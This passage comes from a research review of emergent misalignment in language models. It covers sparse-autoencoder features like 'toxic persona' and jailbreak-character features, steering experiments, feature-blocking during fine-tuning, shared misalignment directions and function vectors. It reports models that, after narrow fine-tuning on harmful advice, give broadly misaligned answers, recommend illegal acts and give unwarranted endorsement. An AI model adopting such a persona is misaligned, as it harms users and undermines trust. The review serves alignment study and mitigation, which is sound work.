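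### Several features, not one

The other nine features don't fit well with the view of emergent misalignment as a single villainous character, which the name "toxic persona" suggests. Several represent kinds of sarcasm, including bad advice given as satire and sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Others relate to understatement, scathing reviews and conflict in fan fiction. The sarcasm features point in related but distinct directions.

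The features also have different effects. Steering with the toxic-persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. Wang and colleagues found similar differences among fine-tuned models, depending on their training data.

| Fine-tuning data | Features that stood out | Behavior that stood out |
|---|---|---|
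| Obviously wrong advice | Satire, and sarcasm in fiction | More satirical or absurd answers |
| Subtly wrong advice | Understatement | Fewer illegal recommendations and fewer absurd answers |
| Insecure code | The pattern least like the others | Less misalignment overall, but more talk of control and privacy violations |

No single feature reproduced any model's mix of bad behavior. Wang and colleagues call the links between features and behavior suggestive, and they think explaining those links may require tracing the connections between features. Single features also make up little of the shift from fine-tuning in Arditi and Chen's two models. None of the ten features they singled out had a cosine above 0.15 with the full shift, so each accounts for at most about 2% of its squared length.

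The first search covered only features whose activation rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several of the important ones are active on advice, explanations and answers to questions. The feature that fell furthest is most active on the tokens that open each of the assistant's replies. Steering to restore it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But subtracting such features from the original model often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI's researcher concludes that the misaligned features drive the bad behavior, while the assistant features protect against it.

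Ranking features by how much they change can also miss the ones that matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried a method that needs only the misaligned model. They collected misaligned and aligned answers that it had given to the same prompts, and estimated how much each feature contributed to each answer:

$$\delta_i = -\,(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

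Here $a$ is the activation at a token of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to $a$. The score is high if the feature is more active than usual and that extra activity makes the answer more likely. They then subtracted the scores for the aligned answers from those for the misaligned ones. The 100 features with the largest differences included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 whose activation had risen most.

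The same feature topped the new list for both broad misalignment after training on wrong health advice and the model's habit of endorsing users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. It is most active on heated political argument, and the team named it "provocative". This fits poorly with a strict persona account, because one of the strongest ways to make the model misaligned looks more like an inflammatory way of talking than a character.

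### Four open models and the text behind the features

In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues repeated the search on four open-weight models with a better control. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another on good answers to the same kinds of question. Comparing the two copies let them cancel out changes that any training on the subject would cause.

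Most of the features that changed were unrelated to alignment, and many of them tracked the structure of a conversation. But groups of features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in every model. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell, as in GPT-4o. The team used the features' descriptions to select 25 to 39 candidates per model, then steered aligned models with them, accepting only settings at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

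| Model | Features tested | Features that induced misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |

One feature in Gemma 3 produced a rate far above the 16.7% to 35.0% from fine-tuning. It is most active on attempts to turn the assistant "uncensored" or "evil", which makes it the closest counterpart to the toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o. Features drawn at random from the same pool had an average best rate of 0.2% or less in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features.

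Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature had risen and how strongly it steered the model. How well a feature induced misalignment also didn't predict how well it reversed it. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the feature that induced the most misalignment did not realign the fine-tuned models across the three subjects. Adding back a suppressed feature sometimes worked better. In Llama, adding back a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced the misalignment rate after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

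The team also tested whether the web documents that activate these features could cause misalignment. For each of 23 features, they fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 documents that activated it most. The feature's activation rose in 21 cases, and 8 of those increases were among the 200 largest. However, the models became incoherent and did not show clear, broad misalignment. Rewriting the documents as replies to a user, while preserving their content and tone, did not help. The strongest effect was a misalignment rate of 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent.

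When a language model instead used each document as the starting point for a new question and answer, the resulting data did produce misalignment, at rates of up to 10.4% with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. The data also worked on a model other than the one whose feature had picked out the documents. Data built the same way from random documents gave 4.0% in the same setting, so the documents' content accounts for only part of the effect.

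In Liu and colleagues' prompting experiments, reckless advice misaligned Gemini when it appeared as an assistant's past behavior but not when it appeared in quoted documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may likewise attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than teach a new one, with the model-written examples efficiently evoking that character. The parallel is imperfect because the rewritten web documents also appeared as the assistant's replies and still had little effect. The way language models phrase their answers may matter, but this experiment can't separate phrasing from format.

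The tracing is also limited because the developers of these four models have not published their pretraining data. The million documents are a stand-in, so they indicate what kind of text a feature matches but not which text created it.

### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Steering shows that a feature can cause misalignment, but not that training relies on it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this by penalizing a set of features while the model learned. They used a procedure much like Wang and colleagues' to choose 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B, comparing the original with a version trained on bad financial advice. During a fresh round of fine-tuning, they ran a frozen copy of the original model alongside the one in training. They added a penalty for every feature that moved past its original level in the direction they had linked to misalignment. For features that rise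 with misalignment, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\max\big(0,\; z_i^{\text{trained}} - z_i^{\text{original}}\big)^2\Big]$$

and for features that fall, the two terms swap places. The total loss is the usual training loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, so $\lambda$ sets how strongly training resists the change.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers on held-out questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8% at $\lambda = 100{,}000$, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Freezing the layers above the penalized one removed most of this incoherence. The model still gave the bad financial advice it had been trained to give, whereas in Nadaf's experiment, removing a prompt-derived subspace during training also eliminated the narrow behavior.

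Penalizing the 20 features from the financial data also cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six training subjects, including law, health and careers. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Penalizing random features, or those that had changed most, gave little or no reduction by comparison. Different kinds of bad advice therefore seem to produce misalignment partly through the same features, though each may involve its own mixture of features.

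But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training past one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so changes to those layers were not necessary to get around the penalty. When they replaced the activations at the penalized layer with the original model's, token by token as the model wrote its answers, the misalignment disappeared. The signal must therefore already be present at that layer, in directions that the penalty doesn't cover. A second search found new features there that could steer misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept the rate lower.

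The features seem to be the easiest route to misalignment, but not the only one. If fine-tuning can take another route when these features are blocked, a prompt might also reach a similar character by a different route. *BLOCK-EM* can't show whether prompts do this, because it selected all 20 features by comparing models before and after training.

### The Assistant inside prompted personas

The closest equivalent for prompts is *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which studied harmless characters. The team gave emotional messages to Gemma-3-4B in its default mode and under system prompts that made it a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy. In a third setting, the model wrote stories with their own characters. The team recorded sparse-autoencoder features at the boundaries between speakers' turns and on the words "you" and "I". They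 discarded features that were equally common in every setting or that depended on the exact wording of the prompt, then steered the model with the rest to learn what they do.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Shared by the Assistant and the prompted personas | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Shared by the Assistant and the story setting | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The prompted personas kept a good part of the Assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from each of the four personas, including Poppy. Features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from the stories. The personas moved further from the Assistant in deeper layers, as features for a tone of voice or a theme such as teaching or machinery became active. Danilov and colleagues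 found the same broad pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The exact counts depend on their thresholds and on labels that a judge model helped assign.

They also found features that distinguish immersed performance from the Assistant's detached voice. One in Gemma was active in 4.3% of ordinary Assistant replies, 45% of replies from the teacher (the persona most like the Assistant), and at least 97.5% of replies from the janitor, the robot and the dog. Subtracting this feature made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a part. The feature sometimes became active without any role-play instruction, most often when a user expressed stress or anger. In long emotional conversations, the Gemma feature was highly active from the first reply, while a similar feature in Llama started at zero and reached the level of a prompted persona by the fourth turn.

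Prompting a harmless character thus seems to add a performance on top of the Assistant, while training on bad advice weakens the Assistant's own features. The difference may be one of degree, because the persona prompts also weakened features for the Assistant's traits. These were active in about 82% of samples in the default mode and 57% under the prompts. All four personas were also benign, and a prompt for a villain may suppress far more of the Assistant than a prompt for a janitor.

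## Do separately fine-tuned models converge on one direction?

If fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on reckless financial advice shift a model in the same direction, that direction probably existed in the original model. Convergence between separately fine-tuned models has therefore become one of the main arguments that a misaligned persona exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that different fine-tuned models converged on the same linear representation of general misalignment. Other groups have since found models that don't fit this pattern, and few of the experiments include a prompted model.

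### Taking the direction from one model and removing it from others

The team first described the direction in 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, then took the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers at each of the model's 48 layers. Unlike a persona vector, this direction comes from a model whose weights have changed. Adding it to the original chat model at a central layer made up to half of the answers misaligned.

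In the removal experiments that Nadaf summarizes, a fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Removing the direction found at layer 24 from every layer lowered the rate to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone lowered it to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models fine-tuned on other data and with other adapter settings eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment. Directions extracted separately from each model had a cosine above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers. Nadaf's own comparison of shifts in three published models also found strong agreement.

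These results show that the fine-tuned models have something important in common, but all of them began as the same released checkpoint, so the convergence is between updates to one starting point, as Nadaf notes. The direction also comes from models that are already misaligned. Soligo's team hypothesized that it had a related role in the original model, based on how well it transfers. They cautioned that one effective direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions. When they built directions only from misaligned answers about gender, medicine or money, each one steered the model toward that kind of misalignment, although its cosine similarity with the general direction was between 0.65 and 0.95.

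### A rank-1 adapter adds one fixed vector

Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple adapter can amount to steering. For a rank-1 adapter, a short calculation shows how close the two are. Let $W$ be a weight matrix that writes a layer's result into the residual stream, and let $x$ be the vector it acts on. The adapter adds to $W$ the product of two vectors, $b$ and $a$:

$$(W + b\,a^{\top})\,x = Wx + (a\cdot x)\,b$$

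Because $a\cdot x$ is a single number, the adapter always shifts the residual stream along $b$, and the input affects only the size and sign of the shift. Ordinary steering is the case in which $a\cdot x$ is the same for every input.

The vector $a$ determines when the adapter acts, and $b$ determines what it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ = (1, −1) and $b$ = (0, 2). For $x$ = (3, 1), the dot product of $a$ and $x$ is 2, so the adapter adds 2$b$ = (0, 4). For $x$ = (2, 2), the dot product is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. If the first $x$ came from a medical question and the second from a cooking question, this adapter would change only the medical answer.

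A larger adapter may also add a single direction in practice, although it has several such pairs and could add different vectors to different inputs. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines adapters that teach a model something it then applies well beyond the training examples. The researchers recorded the vectors that an adapter added on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly any two of the 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding a single direction in varying amounts.

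Emergent misalignment seems to need slightly more than one direction. In a model with nine rank-1 adapters, Soligo's team found that two mainly tracked bad medical advice, while six others tracked misalignment on other subjects. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported this division. The division is only approximate, because classifiers that used one number from each adapter to sort answers by subject and alignment were at most 69% accurate.

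### Two nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects

The vector $b$ learned by a rank-1 adapter and the general misalignment direction $v$ both make the model misaligned, but they are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity was 0.04, about three times the typical size for random vectors of the same dimension. If fine-tuning with a rank-1 adapter is a kind of steering, $b$ should resemble $v$ more closely than this.

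Each vector might contain the same useful component along with a lot of irrelevant material. Write $b = u + n_1$ and $v = u + n_2$, where $u$ has length 1 and the two remainders are perpendicular to it and to each other. If each remainder has length $L$, then

$$\cos(b,v) = \frac{1}{1+L^2}$$

A cosine of 0.04 gives $L^2 = 24$, so the irrelevant part would be almost five times as long as the useful one. To test the overlap, the team removed the part of $b$ that lies along $v$. That part holds only 0.16% of $b$'s squared length, but removing it cut misalignment from 17% to 13%. The small overlap may matter, though most of the effect of $b$ remained without it.

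The other possibility is that later layers turn different vectors into similar ones. For example, a later layer might add two coordinates and write the sum into a third. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both would put a 1 in the third coordinate. The team steered the original model with each of the two actual vectors and measured the changes in later layers. By layer 40, the two changes had a cosine of 0.42. This is clear evidence of convergence, but the angle between them is still about 65 degrees, so most of each change is unshared.

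Removing $v$ from the residual stream at layer 24 lowered the misalignment rate from 17% to 4%, a much larger effect than removing it from $b$. The adapter acts at that layer and writes very little along $v$. Unless its output is very large, most of what this ablation removed must have come from earlier layers, which training had not changed. A direction can thus be necessary for misaligned answers without being the one that training wrote, which is a reason to treat ablation results with care. Similarly, Nadaf found that blocking weight updates from writing into the persona subspace did not prevent misalignment.

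### Why training prefers the general lesson

*Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a research update from the same team, describes how difficult it was to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not remove the general misalignment while keeping the bad medical advice. The general misalignment reached zero only when bad medical advice made up about one part in twelve of the mix, and at that point the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

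What worked was a direct penalty for changing the model's behavior elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad medical advice}} + \lambda\, D\big(p_{\text{original}},\, p_{\text{fine-tuned}}\big)_{\text{other subjects}}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models also gave no misaligned answers to those questions, but became broadly misaligned when the team scaled up the trained change, because they had learned general misalignment too weakly for it to show in their answers.

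The team trained narrow and general versions of a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24. They compared each pair in three ways.

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled the trained parameters to different sizes and measured the loss on the medical data. The general version reached a lower loss, and did so at a smaller size.
- **Stability.** They mixed random noise into the parameters, $x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, with $y$ perpendicular to $x$. The loss of the narrow version rose faster as $\varepsilon$ grew.
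- **Persistence.** They removed the penalty from a narrow model and kept training on the same medical data. It drifted back to the general version and became broadly misaligned.

Surprisingly, a generally misaligned model is better at giving bad medical advice than one that specializes in it. In the discussion below the update, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that the usual training loss heavily penalizes rare failures of that test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general model gives every bad token a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.22. The narrow model gives bad tokens a probability of 0.9 when its test works, which is 95% of the time, and 0.01 when it fails. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but so is its average loss, at 0.33.

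A commenter replied that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so the test should rarely fail. Another pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short system prompt that asked for subtle misalignment. A model may learn that short instruction more easily than a rule with a condition attached. The researchers left the question open. In their 2026 paper, they add that the general direction affects the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow one does, which suggests that pretraining made the general direction broadly useful.

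*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) searched for a better-aligned solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to move training away from its current solution. No run was clearly better aligned than another at the same or lower training loss. This fits the preference for the general lesson, though the experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

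The preference may also help explain why lists of old bird names changed GPT-4.1 broadly through fine-tuning but not as demonstrations.

### Shared weights and shared attention heads

Convergence might extend from activations to the weights themselves. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful tasks received similar weight updates, with high cosine similarity and a shared low-dimensional subspace. The researchers also blended pairs of models:

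$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_A + t\,W_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Blending two unrelated solutions this way often works badly. Here the blended models stayed consistently harmful, and their activations were roughly the same blend of the two models' activations. The researchers conclude that training on different narrow tasks leads to the same set of parameter directions.

Nadaf trained four adapters, each on bad data from one domain, and summed them without further training. The sum raised the probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four adapters did individually, although we might expect it to strengthen the effect if all four changed the model in the same way. This is compatible with the blending result, because summing can overshoot where blending doesn't. Nadaf's measure also doesn't distinguish well between harmful and harmless training, since training on a mixture of harmless data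 moved it almost as much as training on harmful data.

Haseeb and Tahir asked in October 2026 whether the models also share attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and used their swapping method to rank 368 heads in each. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, ranked in the top five in all three models. With random rankings, the expected number would be about 0.001. The true baseline is higher, because heads just below the layer where they measured the direction tend to rank higher in any model.

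They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output while the model wrote its answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misalignment rate | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

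The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs between models, the outputs restored on average 59% to 119% of what the receiving model's own heads contributed to its preference for misaligned answers. The medical outputs were the weakest substitute in the financial model, and the sports outputs contributed more in the medical model than its own heads did.

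This is causal evidence that these models rely on common components, but it comes from nine test questions and one training run per dataset. All the example answers used to find the directions came from the medical model. Restoring a head's output also removes the effect of upstream changes on that output, so the heads may carry a signal that training created elsewhere. Haseeb and Tahir found that restoring the medical heads barely affected a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, but they did not rank the heads in that model. If harmless training relies on the same heads, they may generally carry changes in how the model gives advice.

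### Where the agreement breaks down

In each of the three datasets behind most of these results, a user asks for advice and the assistant recommends something dangerous. Li and colleagues argued in August 2026 that this format explains much of the agreement. They rewrote the bad medical advice as programming exercises in which a function returns the advice, and did the same with a dataset of odd artistic tastes. They also rewrote the insecure code as answers to requests for advice. The content stayed the same, but the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions.

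They then extracted misalignment directions from models trained on each version and compared them across layers.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and artistic tastes | 0.80 |
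| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and artistic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The first and fourth rows reproduce the convergence, but the others show that it doesn't extend to every dataset. Drake and Eberstadt had also found that removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model didn't reduce misalignment in a model trained on medical advice. In Li and colleagues' test on Olmo, removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the medical model's misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. They don't report removing a random direction in this test, which would have shown whether removing any direction disturbs the model.

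A forum post compared directions from six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found three groups. The cosine similarity was 0.85 between two medical models from different research groups, 0.75 between the financial and sports models, and 0.41 between the models trained on profanity and on malicious answers, which formed a looser group. The profanity and medical directions had a cosine of about −0.2. The researcher concludes that the groups are independent mechanisms. However, the comparison used each model's most effective layer, which was not always the same, and this can make the directions look more different than they are. The researcher also derived the directions by contrasting harmful with neutral questions, not misaligned with aligned answers.

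Two directions with a low cosine can still have similar effects, as the rank-1 adapter showed. In the same forum comparison, the profanity and malicious directions worked well on models trained on bad advice, but directions from those models had little effect on the profanity and malicious models. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that dissimilar training data can lead to similar effects. They ran Qwen3.5-27B on the same questions before and after fine-tuning and subtracted the average activations. Adding the difference to the original model made it comply with many kinds of harmful requests. The method worked for fine-tuning on insecure code and on medical, financial and sports advice.

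But their benchmarks consist of requests for harmful content, whereas emergent misalignment involves harmful answers to innocent questions. A vector could raise these scores by weakening refusals, without giving the model a malicious character. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusals.

### Closeness to the training data

Li and colleagues object more broadly that misalignment is ordinary generalization, since it weakens as prompts become less similar to the training prompts. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* supports them, reporting that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts share a similar functional structure and allow a coherent harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning shifts the activations of training and test prompts in similar directions,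 and that these shifts are more similar when the original model already represented the two sets of prompts alike.

All of this is compatible with a common direction. In the rank-1 formula, if $a$ comes to match the training prompts, questions that resemble them produce a larger shift along the same $b$. The low cosines between datasets in different formats are harder to reconcile with a single direction.

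Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's position along its misalignment direction predicts how evil an answer will be. They appended random tokens to the eight standard questions, which left the meaning largely unchanged. The evil score for the same question varied by 51 to 74 points on average, depending on the tokens. In three fine-tuned models, the correlation between the score and the position along the misalignment direction was 0.34, 0.69 and −0.06. A direction fitted to predict evil scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, partly because they had chosen it for its predictions on other questions. Still, the misalignment direction does not appear to predict reliably how evil a single answer will be, even in models where steering along it works.

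### A less stable effect than it first seemed

Early studies of rank-1 adapters reported a sudden change during training, in which the adapter's vector rotated sharply at about the time when misalignment appeared. Such a rotation would suggest that the model had locked on to an existing direction. *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) looked for the same signature in Qwen2.5-14B while alternating between risky and safe financial advice. To measure rotation, the researchers compared the adapter's vector $w$ at step $t$ with its values five steps earlier and later:

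$$\rho_t = \cos\big(w_{t+5}-w_t,\; w_{t-5}-w_t\big)$$

This measure is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself. It spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with a rise in misalignment or recur in later phases. The size of the training updates gave no consistent signal either.

This finding counts against using such rotations as a warning sign. It is weaker evidence about convergence, because the study tracked the adapters' weights and did not compare misalignment directions in the activations. Soligo's team had already found that the sudden change disappears when they train a plain steering vector instead of an adapter. They attribute the change to an adapter's several parts learning together, so a model that doesn't show it may still have the direction.

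In the study, the long safe answers that quickly cured the model's misalignment also seemed to protect it from later bad training. When answers were the same length, the model became misaligned again in each risky training phase, so the misalignment itself was reproducible. Answer length could also confound the convergent direction if the misaligned and aligned answers used to find it differed in length.

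### Depth matters for fine-tuning but not for steering

If fine-tuning simply steered a model along an existing direction, training and steering should depend on the choice of layer in the same way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this in November 2026. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the rate of the behavior there, $p_{\text{in}}$, and in another domain, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two rates followed a simple rule:

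$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and about 98% becomes 2. The slope $\beta$ indicates how strongly the behavior spreads as the model learns it better. With all layers trained, models of different sizes and families fell close to the same line for each pair of domains. Changing the adapter rank or the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, moved the slope by at most 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B.

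Training only three consecutive layers made a larger difference. For unsafe behavior that spread from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 after training the first three layers and 0.37 after training the last three. If both lines had an intercept of −0.5 (an invented figure), a model that gives unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 78% of the time after early-layer training and 59% after late-layer training. Across models and pairs of domains, the slope was lower for the last layers than for the first in 48 of 50 comparisons. Depth made almost no difference for sycophancy, which spread to other domains nearly in full.

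Mukherjee and colleagues then steered Qwen2.5-14B along directions built from unsafe and safe answers, one layer at a time and at many strengths. Steering produced unsafe answers most often at the middle layers and rarely at the earliest and latest layers. The slope showed no consistent trend with depth, whereas it declined steadily when the same model was fine-tuned. The slopes were noisy at layers where steering barely worked, so the test could have missed a weak trend.

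Beckmann and Butlin interpret the sharp peak of steering in the central layers as a sign that persona directions act as switches, which must be set before the model determines how to answer. Training late layers would then spread the behavior less because those layers come after the switch. Training early layers could still affect the switch if later layers convert the changes into the right direction, as seems to happen with the rank-1 adapter. This explanation is speculative, and Mukherjee and colleagues leave the cause open. Their result shows that fine-tuning a layer does more than add a fixed vector there. A trained layer's effect can depend on the input, and late layers may have more of the information needed to limit a behavior to one subject.

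### Comparing trained models with prompted ones

Even perfect agreement among fine-tuned models would not show whether prompting moves a model in the same direction. Suppose that, in three dimensions, training on medical advice moves a model by (4, 3, 0) and training on financial advice moves it by (3, 4, 0). The cosine between these shifts is 0.96. It stays 0.96 whether a villain prompt moves the model by (0, 0, 5), which has a cosine of 0 with both shifts, or by (1, 1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.99 with both. Some of the agreement could also come from fine-tuning in general, since harmless training moves models along some of the same directions as harmful training.

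Li and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning, though they compared behavior, not internal directions. They gave unmodified models either a system prompt telling them to be evil or eight examples of evil answers to the standard questions, and compared them with models fine-tuned on insecure code. They used their 2,000 unfiltered user questions, so the contrast could not have come from filtering the questions with an evil prompt. For each method, they calculated the correlation between how evil an answer was and how far its question was from the insecure-code training prompts.

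| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

The averages support Li and colleagues' view that fine-tuning differs from a prompted change of persona. But the system-prompt average combines strong correlations in opposite directions, which offset each other. In Olmo, the evil prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning.

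Distance from the insecure code is also a poor measure for the prompted models, which never saw that code. Their demonstrations answered open-ended chat questions, which are probably far from code. If demonstrations most affect answers to similar questions, the prompted models' answers should become more evil as questions get farther from the code, and in three of the four models they did. A fair comparison would measure distance from the demonstrations instead, and it could show that prompting and fine-tuning generalize in the same way from different starting points.

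The internal version of the test would take the convergent direction from fine-tuned models and remove it from the original model while it responds to a villain prompt or reckless demonstrations. If this eliminated the prompted misalignment, and removing a random direction with as much activity did not, the prompted misalignment would also depend on the direction the fine-tuned models share.

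## Function vectors and a model of demonstrations as evidence

Few of the directions discussed so far came from demonstrations. Researchers first used small tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, to study how models learn from demonstrations. In 2023, two groups independently found that a model condenses the examples in its prompt into something close to a single vector.

### Condensing examples into one vector

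Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They proposed that the earlier layers turn the examples into a "task vector" at the final arrow, and that the later layers apply it to the query, "Corn". This is awkward to test, because the final arrow can draw on both the examples and the query at every layer. They separated the two steps like this:

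1. They gave the model the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and recorded the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer. This recording is the task vector.
2. They ran the model again on the real query and an arrow, with no examples.
3. During the second run, they replaced the arrow's residual stream at the same layer with the task vector.

The second run contains no examples, so any information the model has about the task must come from the vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they reached with the examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

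The vector can also override examples that are still in the prompt. In one test, the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, while the inserted vector came from a task that turns them into "-ing" forms. The model followed the vector 95% of the time, and it did so 77% and 78% of the time in two other pairs of conflicting tasks. All of these tasks have one-token answers. Hendel and colleagues don't explain how the model forms the vector, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the demonstrations. If so, each example would contribute its own share.

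### The heads that carry a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular attention heads. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts with correct demonstrations. They then ran the model on prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, so that the task was no longer clear, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

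$$\text{score}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

The same few heads scored highly across many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the set $\mathcal{A}$ contains 10 of the 448 heads. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model got right with ten examples in the prompt, so the figures measure how much of that ability the vector restores. In GPT-J, adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave an accuracy of only 9.5%, probably because that average also includes much that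 is unrelated to the task.

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time, and adding the antonym vector raised this to 67.7%. Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The result made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic failed for antonyms and for translation into French.

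The head search is laborious. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a shortcut that ranks heads by how much their output on task prompts differs from their average output on general text. The method needs one pass per prompt and builds the function vector from these differences.

### How a function vector differs from a persona vector

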